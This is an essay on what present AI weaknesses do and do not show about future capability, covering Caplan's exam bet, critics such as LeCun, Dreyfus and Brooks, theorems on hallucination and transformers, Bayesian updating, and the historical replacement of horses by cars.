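# Extrapolating from current AI limitations: what present weaknesses do and do not show about future capability

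## How a present weakness becomes a forecast

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often start when someone sees a current system fail at a task and infers that machines will not manage it for many years, or ever. A limitation is something that a system fails to do, or does unreliably, at a stated date and under stated test conditions. Extrapolation projects a measurement beyond the dates for which anyone has data. Economists, AI researchers and investors disagree about how far a limitation can support an extrapolation. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people use the sentence "AI cannot do X" to make three different claims.

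The economist Bryan Caplan made an inference of this kind in January 2023. *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, published on 9 January, describes how he gave ChatGPT, then about six weeks old, a university exam in labour economics. The chatbot scored 31 out of 100. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan then bet $500 that no AI would earn an A on at least five of six such exams by 30 January 2029. Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at the institute Epoch AI, took the other side.

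A common reply to this inference is that early cars also lost races to horses. Cars kept improving while horses stayed about the same, so the early races didn't predict later ones well.

In Caplan's case the reply proved right within three months. Barnett reported in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that GPT-4, the next model from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, scored 73 on the same exam, a clear A. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he had expected a C within the year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He did not concede the bet, since he still gave himself a 10 to 15% chance of winning it by luck. His first post, which included model answers, might have been in GPT-4's training data. Caplan (2023), in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, addressed this on 3 April with an exam for a new course that had no earlier exams, and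 GPT-4 got the highest mark in the class.

### Three claims in one sentence

"AI cannot do X" may mean that AI fails at X today, that it is not getting any better at X, or that AI of the present kind cannot get past a certain level at X, however much people improve it. Evidence for one of these claims can be nearly worthless as evidence for the others.

Caplan's first post is a good snapshot, or measurement at one date. It gives the questions, the model's answers, the mark for each answer with a reason, and the grade boundaries. Caplan also admits that the marking was not double-blind. But the score of 31 reflects the exam procedure as well as the system. A reader of the later post pointed out that the exam format makes a model write "true" or "false" before it explains anything, so the explanation comes too late to affect the verdict. The same system might well have scored differently if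 it had been asked for the relevant points first, as the reader suggested. However careful the marking, a single score also cannot show a rate of change, because a technology stuck at 31 for a decade and one that scored 5 the year before would both fit this result.

Identifying a trend requires comparable measurements from several dates. Caplan's scores of 31 and 73 come from the same exam, marker and scale, so they show a rise, but two scores cannot distinguish steady progress from a single jump. Coarse scoring can also hide progress. On Caplan's scale, 25 marks and 34 marks are both a D, so a system could gain nine marks without changing its grade. A pass-or-fail test hides even more, because a hopeless system and one just short of the pass mark both get zero. "No AI has ever done X" is therefore weaker evidence that progress has stalled than it sounds.

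Establishing a ceiling requires an explanation of why the way a system works must stop it from improving past a certain point. A list of failures is not enough, and neither is a flat trend, since progress can stop for lack of money or interest. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on flattening curves by the blogger Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of ramjets, whose limit of about 3,500 kilometres an hour a competent engineer could work out. But a ceiling may apply only to one method. By Alexander's account, the airspeed record passed through three or four generations of engine, each of which approached its own limit before a better one replaced it, so aircraft kept getting faster despite the limit on propellers. Someone who shows that today's AI methods cannot do X still needs the further premise that nothing will replace or supplement those methods before concluding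 that AI cannot do X.

Caplan forecast six years ahead from a single snapshot, with no measured trend and no argument for a ceiling. He relied instead on a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among similar past cases. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, but gave no data for the figure. A reader commenting on the post made a stronger objection, that someone who always predicts "no" on such grounds will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters.

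### What the systems are, and what they can do in December 2026

Most of the argument concerns language models, which are programs that learn patterns from a huge body of text and produce new text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. During training, developers adjust the program's internal numbers until its predictions fit the data. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system, and much of the case for expecting further progress rests on developers buying more of it. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a training program checks whether the model's answers are right and strengthens whatever produced the right ones.

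Researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is FrontierMath, which Epoch AI built with more than 60 mathematicians and whose problems typically take a specialist hours or days. A benchmark is saturated once the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Scores then level off because of the test's limits, even if the systems are still improving, and researchers need a harder test to measure further progress.

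An average score also hides jaggedness, the tendency of AI to be strong on some tasks and weak on others that look similar. Caplan gave GPT-4's exam an A overall, for example, with ten out of ten for a question on what the economist Paul Krugman thinks about productivity and jobs. But it got three out of ten for a question on whether licensing car mechanics raises their wages, which needs only elementary supply and demand. ChatGPT had scored zero on the mechanics question, so the weakness shrank between the two models, but by far less than the total mark would suggest.

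The ChatGPT of early 2023 is a poor guide to AI in December 2026. In mid-2024 high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement of a new set of unsolved problems. By the end of 2025 systems were solving problems that only top experts could be expected to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that by July 2026 they had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, such as on the unit distance problem, an old question about how many pairs among a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. AI systems are also strong at programming, but they are weaker at physical tasks. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, or a robot that can do a task without being trained for it.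 The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported his remarks in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*.

### Three positions on what follows

Some people argue that the trend in AI capabilities matters far more than their current level. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) attributes repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness", a failure to grasp how fast repeated doubling adds up. Its main evidence is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. The evaluation group METR measures it, and a simple extrapolation had it doubling every five to seven months. On the same day that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the curve was about to flatten, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the existing trend. This refuted the claim that a plateau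 had arrived, but it is much weaker evidence about where the trend will lead in three years. The projection is also sensitive to the doubling time. Over three years, doubling every seven months multiplies the task length by about 35, while doubling every five months multiplies it by nearly 150.

Alexander accepts that all such growth eventually flattens into an S-curve, but denies that anyone can tell when from the graph alone. For someone who does not understand the process behind a trend, he proposes Lindy's law as a default, which is to expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. In one common version, a trend that has run for *t* years has a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of running at least *s* more years. Alexander counts seven years of rapid AI progress from 2019, which gives a 7/9 chance of at least two more years and a 22% chance of an earlier end. He argues that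 anyone who says the trend will stop short of some level must either produce a better model of the process or explain why this default does not apply.

That is a fair demand, but the answer depends heavily on the date one counts from. Models that reason at length before answering, a product of reinforcement learning, began to appear in late 2024. If their arrival was the last change in the trend, only about two years have passed since, and the same formula gives an even chance of another change within the next two. Alexander himself is unsure what the assumed distribution means for AI. A given weakness also may not follow the trend at all, because AI capabilities are jagged and a general index can climb for years while one particular failure hardly improves.

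LeCun argues that some failures are symptoms of how current methods work. In the 凤凰网 report, he says language models do well at code and mathematics because those consist of fairly predictable sequences, whereas most of what happens in the world is much harder to predict than text. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, and no AI has matched that. LeCun wants to build "world models", systems that learn physical regularities and cause and effect and can predict the results of their own actions. He thinks language models are a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), and he left Meta to work on the alternative. This is a proper ceiling claim because it gives a mechanism, but it applies only to language models, and LeCun expects another kind of system to succeed.

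Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds a milder version of this view. In an interview that Timothy B. Lee discussed in the newsletter Understanding AI in October 2025, Karpathy complained that reinforcement learning judges a long chain of reasoning by its final answer alone, whereas a person would look back and find the step that went wrong. He expected the field to need several major changes of method and to find them.

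Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, is often placed in the same group, but his recent claim is weaker than saying the models have a ceiling. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) repeats that the models lack reliability, then allows that there is an argument that things are improving, though perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested. This claim is about the pace of improvement relative to the investment, so better models could refute it without settling what language models can ultimately do.

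A third group distrusts projection in either direction. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks says that nobody can estimate how hard human-level intelligence will be to build, because nobody knows what the technology will look like. He compares this to the situation two hundred years ago, when no one could have argued convincingly about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon, because no one knew how the energy of chemical reactions compared with the pull of the Earth. Yet Brooks also says that human-level intelligence will stay out of reach for "a long, long time". The two claims seem hard to reconcile, because if the difficulty is unknown, a short wait is as hard to rule out as a long one.

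Steve Newman makes a more careful case in *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, 2023), arguing that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. A driverless car has to keep to its lane before its makers can send it out to meet windblown rubbish. It then has to cope with rubbish before it can cover enough miles to meet fire crews, pranksters who put traffic cones on its bonnet, or wet concrete, which one car drove into. Estimates that start from current abilities therefore tend to be too optimistic about the whole problem. But Newman adds that AI may master a particular task unexpectedly fast because the task turns out not to need general intelligence, as was the case with chess.

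The history of talking to computers fits his first point. Pieraccini (2026) recalls in *The AI Illusion* that many people in speech technology in the 1990s thought natural spoken dialogue was a few years away, and they went on thinking so for decades. It took nearly thirty more years and "a completely different technology". Caplan's forecast was years too late and the speech engineers' forecast was decades too early, but both were based on the state of the art at the time.

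Analogies do not settle the disagreement. A commenter in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* (2021) compared believers in AI progress to a Stone Age man who piles up rocks and dreams of a modern skyscraper. In the analogy, no amount of rock will produce a skyscraper, and the metallurgy that would make one possible has no visible connection with towers. Scott Alexander replied that each side picks the precedent that suits it. The history of the car can support either side. The essay *This is NOT the worst LLM you'll ever use* asks drivers whether their present car is really the slowest they will ever own. Top speeds rose from 10 to 330 miles an hour in about 150 years, but the improvements that came to matter were brakes, airbags and fuel economy.

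### Capability and adoption

Much of the evidence offered for AI's weaknesses concerns adoption, which is how widely people use a technology, rather than capability, which is what it can do. Adoption can lag capability by decades. Drawing on the economist Paul David, Lee recounts in Understanding AI that manufacturers could buy electric motors from the 1880s, but factories did not use them widely until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one shaft. To gain much from electricity, its owners had to put a motor at each workstation and rearrange the building, and they needed years of trial and error to learn how.

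Marcus has treated poor returns from AI as a sign that the models are unreliable. In a 2025 newspaper article he cited an MIT study in which 95% of companies that tried out AI found little or no return. Lee checked the study and found that the figure applied to custom-built business tools. Trials of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful use 40% of the time, and the researchers blamed the custom tools' failures on poor fit with the way firms already worked. Marcus made the same inference again in November 2026. Unreliable models may explain the poor returns, but so may firms' failure so far to reorganise around a capable technology, and the returns alone do not show which explanation is right.

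People also make the opposite mistake when they take a new high score as a sign that the economy is about to change. Karpathy said in an interview that he had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in data on economic output and could not find it, because each spread so slowly that its effect was indistinguishable from ordinary growth.

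## Arguments from principle about what machines cannot do

Before any AI existed to test such claims on, people were already claiming that machines had permanent limits. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) collected a group of these claims under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". People who argue this way grant that machines can do everything they have been seen to do, but insist that no machine will ever do some other thing, X. Turing's examples of X include having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, falling in love, and enjoying strawberries and cream.

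Turing noted that people seldom supported these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from experience without knowing it. Someone who has seen thousands of machines, each ugly, built for a narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, concludes that all machines must be like that. He compared this to English children who have heard many people talk, but only in England, and decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

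Turing also attributed the limitations of existing machines to their small storage. Until shortly before he wrote, even a thousand digits had been a rare capacity, and he thought the complaint that machines lack variety of behaviour was really a complaint about storage. This is the more useful half of his reply, because anyone who knows the cause of a limitation can check whether that cause is going away. Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage to do well at the imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He thought ten million practicable with the techniques of 1950. He expected writing the program to be harder. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people would have needed fifty years, so he suggested building a machine that could learn as a child does and teaching it.

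These points remove a bad reason for thinking that machines will never do something, but they don't show that machines will do it soon. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. His objection to generalizing from limited experience also applies to optimists. Someone who has watched AI improve quickly since 2019 has seen one family of methods during one period of heavy investment, and could be as wrong about the next decade as Turing's English children were in assuming that everyone speaks English.

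### Dreyfus and the first step fallacy

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that there are limits to what computers can do. He began with the field's record, which he read as early successes followed by unexpected trouble. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 a program that Simon had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. The only improvement Dreyfus found in nine years of computer chess was that programs had moved from a six-by-six board to a full one, where they still played badly.

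Machine translation had gone the same way. Dreyfus quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who said that researchers had solved many problems in their first year and thought a working system was close, when they had solved only the simplest problems. Bar-Hillel called this the first step fallacy, which treats limited early success as a sign that the whole project will succeed. Dreyfus compares it to a man climbing a tree to reach the moon, who is still making progress as he inches up the last branches. He also compares it to alchemists who got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt and, encouraged, spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. People did eventually make gold from lead, but they did it by changing the atomic nucleus, which no alchemist was getting closer to doing.

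The fallacy is real, because a rising score is progress towards a distant goal only if the same method can reach that goal. We cannot tell from the score alone whether it can, so Dreyfus needed a second argument to show that the method would fall short.

Hubert Dreyfus argued that a digital computer can handle only separate, unambiguous pieces of information, which ordinary life doesn't provide. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, its jockey and its past results. Occasionally the deciding fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A machine that checked every such fact would never finish, and one that left them out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Dreyfus thought people keep such possibilities on the fringes of consciousness and notice them when they matter. Language poses a similar problem,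 since each word gets its meaning partly from the words around it, whose meanings also depend on context. He concluded that computers would manage simple formal tasks such as draughts but would get only a little way with chess and Go. He thought they would be unable to translate natural language or recognise varied or distorted patterns.

In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1959) had reached the same conclusion about translation. His best-known example is the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader knows how big boxes and pens are and so takes the pen to be a child's playpen. A translation program would need that sort of knowledge about everything, and Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to expect anyone could provide it.

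A digital computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, another beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and language models running on digital computers now translate. Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel had described quite well what these tasks require. Their mistake was to assume, almost without saying so, that somebody has to write down the relevant facts and rules in advance. Computers succeeded at chess through much faster search, and at translation by learning from examples, without developers ever telling them facts such as how big a playpen is.

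To his credit, Dreyfus left room for a different kind of machine. He quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities, which is a fair description of a neural network, the type of program behind language models. His argument therefore holds up reasonably well as a limit on hand-written rules, but not on digital computers in general. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, objected to judging machines by introspection. A chess player's feeling of zeroing in on a weak square describes one way to find a good move, but Dreyfus had no proof that it was the only way.

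### Brooks on machines that nobody has built

Rodney Brooks warns against the opposite error of crediting future machines with whatever present ones lack. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), he imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. After watching it light up a dark chapel and play church music, Newton would not know that it needed recharging and could not rule out that it might turn lead into gold. People are in much the same position with imagined AI. When Brooks doubts a claim about it, they reply that he does not understand how powerful it will be, and no evidence could refute that reply.

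The claim "a later model will fix that" can be just as empty, since it can be said of any weakness at any time. It becomes a forecast when the speaker says what change will remove the weakness and by when.

Brooks also separates performance from competence. A person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could not, and people overrated them by assuming they had the rest of a person's competence. Brooks uses this distinction to caution against reading too much into successes, but it applies equally to failures. A person who gets simple sums wrong will not do research mathematics, but we can infer little from that about a machine that makes the same mistakes.

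Some of his evidence is now out of date. In the longer version of the essay, Brooks (2017) wrote that no program at the time could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He used this to argue that machines able to improve their own code were a long way off, but programming is now among the things AI does best. He accepted that human-level AI is possible in principle, though he added that people may not be clever enough to build it.

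Brooks's later analogy with flight makes the same point as the tree-climber. He argues that however much engineers improve aircraft, winged flight will not take anyone to the Moon, because that needs rockets, which work on different principles. Physics tells us this about aircraft, since wings need air, but nobody has a comparable law about programs that learn. Brooks acknowledges that he held the belief before he found the analogy. A reader of his blog suggested another precedent. People once believed that making the molecules of living things required a vital force, but chemists then made increasingly complex ones, step by step.

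### Structural arguments from 2025 and 2026

Today's critics can examine much better systems than Dreyfus could. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that language models' uneven abilities result from the kind of systems they are. She cites an experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered this way.

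Mitchell's explanation is that people learn by acting on the world, out of curiosity and with something at stake, whereas a language model has no body or motives and learns by predicting the next word. She quotes a 2022 essay in which Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe."

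The second step of this argument is weaker than the first. Errors like the kiwi one suggest that the models work differently from people, but a system that works differently need not keep failing at the same tasks, as computer chess showed. The description of the models as passive predictors is also less accurate now that many of them go through reinforcement learning.

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well to cases like those they trained on and badly to cases outside that range. He wants developers to combine them with symbolic programs, which apply an explicit rule to any input. This account fits the kiwi result. But a language model that writes a short program and runs it already uses explicit rules, and Marcus counts such systems as a vindication. If he is right about that, his argument implies a limit on neural networks working alone, but not on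 the combined systems that companies now sell.

LeCun supports his case against training AI on text alone with a calculation, reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). He says that a large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, each roughly a word and stored in three bytes. That makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100, and includes nearly all the public text on the internet. He compares this with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve. That comes to about 115 terabytes, so by his estimate a small child has already seen as much data as the largest models have read.

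The arithmetic is right, but bytes measure storage rather than how much there is to learn. One moment of vision is almost the same as the next, while a page of text contains what somebody thought was worth writing down. Children born blind learn to talk and reason without any of those 115 terabytes. The conclusion also applies only to models trained on text alone, and developers already train many models on images as well.

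LeCun's other argument is about action, and it is why he wants to build world models. He said in April that almost no current agents (AI systems that take actions) can predict the results of what they do, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he also asked for consistent memory, planning at several levels, and safety by design instead of by later adjustment.

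The argument is most persuasive where mistakes have serious consequences. An agent that writes software can run the program, see it fail and try again, so it can do well even if it predicts the results of its actions poorly, but a robot carrying a pan of hot oil can't safely rely on trial and error. That would fit LeCun's remark at Davos in January, reported by Fortune (2026), that language models succeed "because language is easy". He told the audience at Brown that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

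In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write that current models cannot learn as humans do. They propose a design that would learn partly by watching and partly by acting, with internal signals to switch between the two.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem lies in how machines learn. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. To explain this, he compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for only 100 hours, also does very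 well, and has the better career. He said the models are even more extreme than the first student, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then make up more. He suspects that companies also choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on, which would help explain how models can score highly and still fail in strange ways.

Sutskever considers whether evolution could explain why people learn from fewer examples than models do. It might for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He thinks a five-year-old sees well enough to drive, despite having spent most of their life at home and seen little variety, which is also evidence against LeCun's emphasis on the volume of visual data. But evolution cannot have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming, and people learn those from far fewer examples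 too. He infers that people have some better general method of learning, and that this proves "it can be done". His one reservation is that neurons may do more computing than researchers think. He declined to describe the method he has in mind, so nobody outside his company can judge how close it is.

The critics' disagreement about the cause matters for forecasting. If the problem is reliance on text, video and robot data should help. If Mitchell is right that machines lack a body and motives, more kinds of data may not be enough. If Sutskever is right, a better training method could suddenly remove the weakness without any change to the data.

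### What the theorems prove

A theorem can prove that nothing of a certain kind can exceed a certain limit, which these arguments do not. But the proof is about a mathematical object, so its relevance to AI depends on how closely real systems match the theorem's assumptions.

Several theorems concern hallucinations, the fluent falsehoods that language models produce. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli treat a model as a computable function from questions to answers, and the truth as another computable function that gives each question one right answer. For any collection of models that a computer could list, they construct a world in which every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. The right answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the right answer to the second differs from the first two models' answers, and so on.

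This result still applies to a new design if it is a computer program, and to a model with a calculator added, because the combination is also a computable function. Only a tool that brings in the truth from outside would help. But the theorem also applies to every program ever written, and to people if brains are computable. It gives no error rate, and the questions a model fails on may be ones nobody would ask.

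*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), by Kalai and Vempala, concerns arbitrary facts, such as strangers' birthdays, that can't be worked out from other facts. It assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements turn up. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much the data leave out. A calibrated model has to give about that much probability to statements absent from the training data, and it has no basis for separating the true ones from the false. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then about a fifth or more of the birthdays the model produces will be wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

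This limit has several exceptions. It does not cover arithmetic, or facts that the training text repeats. It applies to a model that has only been trained to predict text, and later training can reduce falsehoods by sacrificing calibration. It also does not apply when a model looks the birthday up instead of relying on its training. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang describe the simplest exception in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A program that answers only from a stored list and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never states a falsehood, but it is not very useful. The mathematics establishes a trade-off between answering more and erring less, but how often a given product errs has to be measured.

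The second group of theorems concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer produces each word by sending its input through a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the number of layers does not depend on the input's length, and that the precision of the internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of that length. They prove that one pass through the layers can then solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve.

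For example, suppose someone puts five different objects under five cups and reads out a long list of swaps. A person can keep track by following the swaps one at a time, but a transformer's single pass has a fixed number of layers, however long the list is. If TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, as most complexity theorists believe, no such transformer can give the final positions in one pass for lists of every length, though one may still manage short lists.

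The same two researchers then studied models that can write intermediate results and read them back. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that a number of steps proportional to the length of the input is enough for problems like the cups. The model writes down the arrangement after each swap, and each step needs only the last arrangement and the next swap. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the input length, a slightly idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual mathematical standard for practical computation.

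This shows that suitable values for the model's internal numbers exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma (2024) trained small transformers on several step-by-step problems, including one like the cups problem, and found that writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in models with few layers.

The theorem about a single pass still holds, but developers got around it by letting models write before answering. ChatGPT had a similar handicap on Bryan Caplan's exam, where it had to give its verdict before its reasons. Someone could have measured that weakness correctly and still been wrong to project it onto systems that reason first.

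### How much a failure should change a forecast

Most claims about permanent limits are not backed by a theorem, so a forecaster has to decide how strongly a failure supports them. Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster takes the prior odds that a permanent barrier exists and multiplies them by the probability of the evidence if there is a barrier, divided by its probability if there isn't. All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

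Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a task is permanently beyond AI and that AI will master it within three years, and today's best system fails at it. Failure is certain if there is a permanent barrier, and still very likely, say 90%, if AI will master the task within three years. The odds of a barrier therefore rise from 1 to 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, and the forecaster's belief in one rises from 50% to about 53%. The failure is almost no evidence of a barrier because it was likely either way.

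Now suppose that two new generations of models arrive and neither does any better at the task. The forecaster gives this a probability of 90% if there is a barrier and 20% if a solution is on the way, since most abilities improve before they become reliable. This result multiplies the odds of a barrier by 4.5, bringing them to 5 to 1, or a probability of about 83%. Lack of improvement is much stronger evidence of a barrier than failure alone. If scores had risen instead, which the forecaster considers 10% likely with a barrier and 80% likely without one, the probability of a barrier would have dropped to about 12%.

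The jump to 83% depends on assuming a 20% chance of seeing no improvement when no barrier exists. That figure is too low if a pass-or-fail test hides the improvement, or if the developers have not worked on the task. If either possibility raises the chance to 60%, the probability of a barrier is about 63%.

The example also leaves out the possibility that the task is solvable but will take longer than three years. If the probability of a barrier still starts at 50%, a solution within three years and a later one can start at 25% each. If a later solution would make failure today certain and two flat generations 70% likely, the final probabilities are 67% for a barrier, 26% for a later solution, and 7% for a solution within three years. The flat results have cut the chance of an early solution by nearly three-quarters, but the chance that AI will ever master the task has fallen only from a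 half to a third.

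## Cars, tractors and horses

The early car is the standard example of a machine whose failures did not last. People who cite it against AI sceptics rarely say which failures they mean or how long the improvement took, and a forecaster would need to know both. American records are detailed enough to check this for cars, which replaced horses on the roads, and for tractors, which replaced the far larger number of horses and mules on farms.

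### The Chicago race of 1895

On 28 November 1895 six cars set out from Chicago in the first car race held in the United States. Eighty-three had entered, but many of the builders had not finished in time. The course ran 54 miles to Evanston and back, over muddy roads with snowdrifts, and only two cars completed it. Frank Duryea won in 10 hours and 23 minutes, driving a petrol car he had built himself. He averaged about 5 miles an hour, or a little under 7 without the stops, which included two breakdowns that he could repair only at a forge. A horse-drawn sleigh broke a trail through the snow for him over the last 12 miles. The other finisher was a Benz whose driver, Oscar Mueller, had passed out from exposure. A race umpire drove it the rest of the way, and people had to push it in places.

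No horse competed, but an ordinary carriage on a clear street would have been faster. In *The Car Culture*, the historian James Flink puts the top speed of horse-drawn vehicles at 6 to 8 miles an hour in business districts and 10 to 12 in other parts of cities.

The snow explains a good deal of this. On a hot day earlier that month, the same Benz had cruised at 12 miles an hour on a trial run, although it needed cans of ice strapped to its engine and a push up some of the hills. The organisers had wanted to race to Milwaukee but found the roads too poor. Police also stopped two of the drivers on their way into Chicago and made them get horses to pull their cars, because motor vehicles had no right to use the streets. The Chicago result therefore reflected the weather, the roads and the law as well as the car.

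### When cars passed horses

When cars overtook horses depends on the measure. Cars had the higher top speed almost at once. In 1899 a specially built electric racer exceeded 60 miles an hour, faster than any horse can run. Only four states had special rules for cars in 1902, and all four allowed at least 15 miles an hour on the open road.

Cars took a few years longer to become reliable over long distances. In the autumn of 1901 Roy Chapin, a tester at the Olds factory, drove a $650 Oldsmobile 820 miles from Detroit to New York through deep mud in nine days, averaging 14 miles an hour. Three cars crossed the continent in 1903, the first of them in 63 days. In July 1905, 27 of the 34 cars that entered an 870-mile tour of New England finished it, and Flink thinks this settled the question of reliability. Ordinary people's cars were probably less reliable than this result suggests, because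 most of the contestants worked for car companies and drove the newest models. But the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 was a harder test. Cars there ran for days on bare wheel rims after the hot pavement had burst their tyres, and some towed vans whose horses had died of heat and strain.

There is no single date when cars became cheaper than horses, because that depended on how far the owner drove. Flink reports that in many tests a car did about three times the work of a horse for the same running costs, and doctors, who drove long distances on their rounds, found that cars saved them money. But a car cost much more to buy. The magazine Motor Age put a good horse and buggy at about $400 in 1903, when the average car from the main manufacturers' association sold for $1,170. By 1905 that average had risen to $1,784. A buyer had to drive far enough for the saving on each mile to cover the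 extra cost of ownership. In an invented example, a car that cost $100 a year more to own and saved four cents a mile would save money only for someone who drove more than 2,500 miles a year. Flink says the average owner did not drive enough to save anything, so a car could be cheaper than a horse for a doctor but not for a bank clerk in the same town.

The best-known analysis of the number of vehicles in use is Nakicenovic (1986), *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*. The United States had four motor vehicles in use in 1895, about 8,000 in 1900 and nearly half a million in 1910. Nakicenovic counts cars together with horses and mules kept off farms, and finds that cars reached 1% of the total shortly after 1900 and 50% in 1917. By 1930 there were 23 million cars and 0.3 million of these animals. Production shifted slightly earlier, with cars making up half of all new road vehicles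 in 1914 and almost all of them by 1924.

The comparison is rough, as Nakicenovic admits. It counts each animal as one vehicle, although many carriages needed two, and the early estimates of horse numbers are poor. But the production figures, which come from separate records, show much the same pattern.

Nakicenovic fits the data with a logistic curve, the usual formula for an S-curve. If *f* is the car's share of road vehicles, the number of cars per horse is *f*/(1 − *f*), and the formula makes this number grow by the same percentage every year. Going from one car per 99 horses in about 1902 to one per horse in 1917 requires growth of about 35% a year. Someone extrapolating at that rate in 1917 would have predicted about 50 cars per horse in 1930, a good forecast given that the actual figure was about 77.

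The same method can also fail. Nakicenovic used it to project that natural gas would become the main source of energy in the United States after the 1980s, but in 2000 oil was still well ahead of gas. When a technology has only 1% of its market, one that will stall at 5% can look the same as one that will take over.

Around 1930 many analysts made the opposite mistake. Growth in car numbers slowed, and they concluded that the market was saturated. In Nakicenovic's view, growth slowed because cars had run out of horses to replace, and from then on car numbers could grow only as fast as road transport as a whole. That slower growth still took the number of cars from 23 million to 125 million by 1983.

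Electric trams replaced many city horses before there were cars to do so. Flink notes that the trams came in during the late 1880s and quickly displaced the horses that had pulled streetcars. Frank Geels, who studies technological transitions, has used this to correct histories that describe a direct contest between the car and the horse. Trams needed rails and overhead wires, so they could replace horses only on fixed, busy routes, but they did so while the car was still an experiment.

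### What people expected at the time

According to Flink, the sceptics who laugh at the car in the usual version of this analogy are largely a myth. By 1903 Americans commonly believed that the car would soon replace the horse. The principal examiner at the US Patent Office wrote in 1901 that this impression was "as common as it is usually vague". Even the National Grange, a farmers' organisation, resolved in 1905, when farmers were angriest about speeding motorists, that people would have to accept the car.

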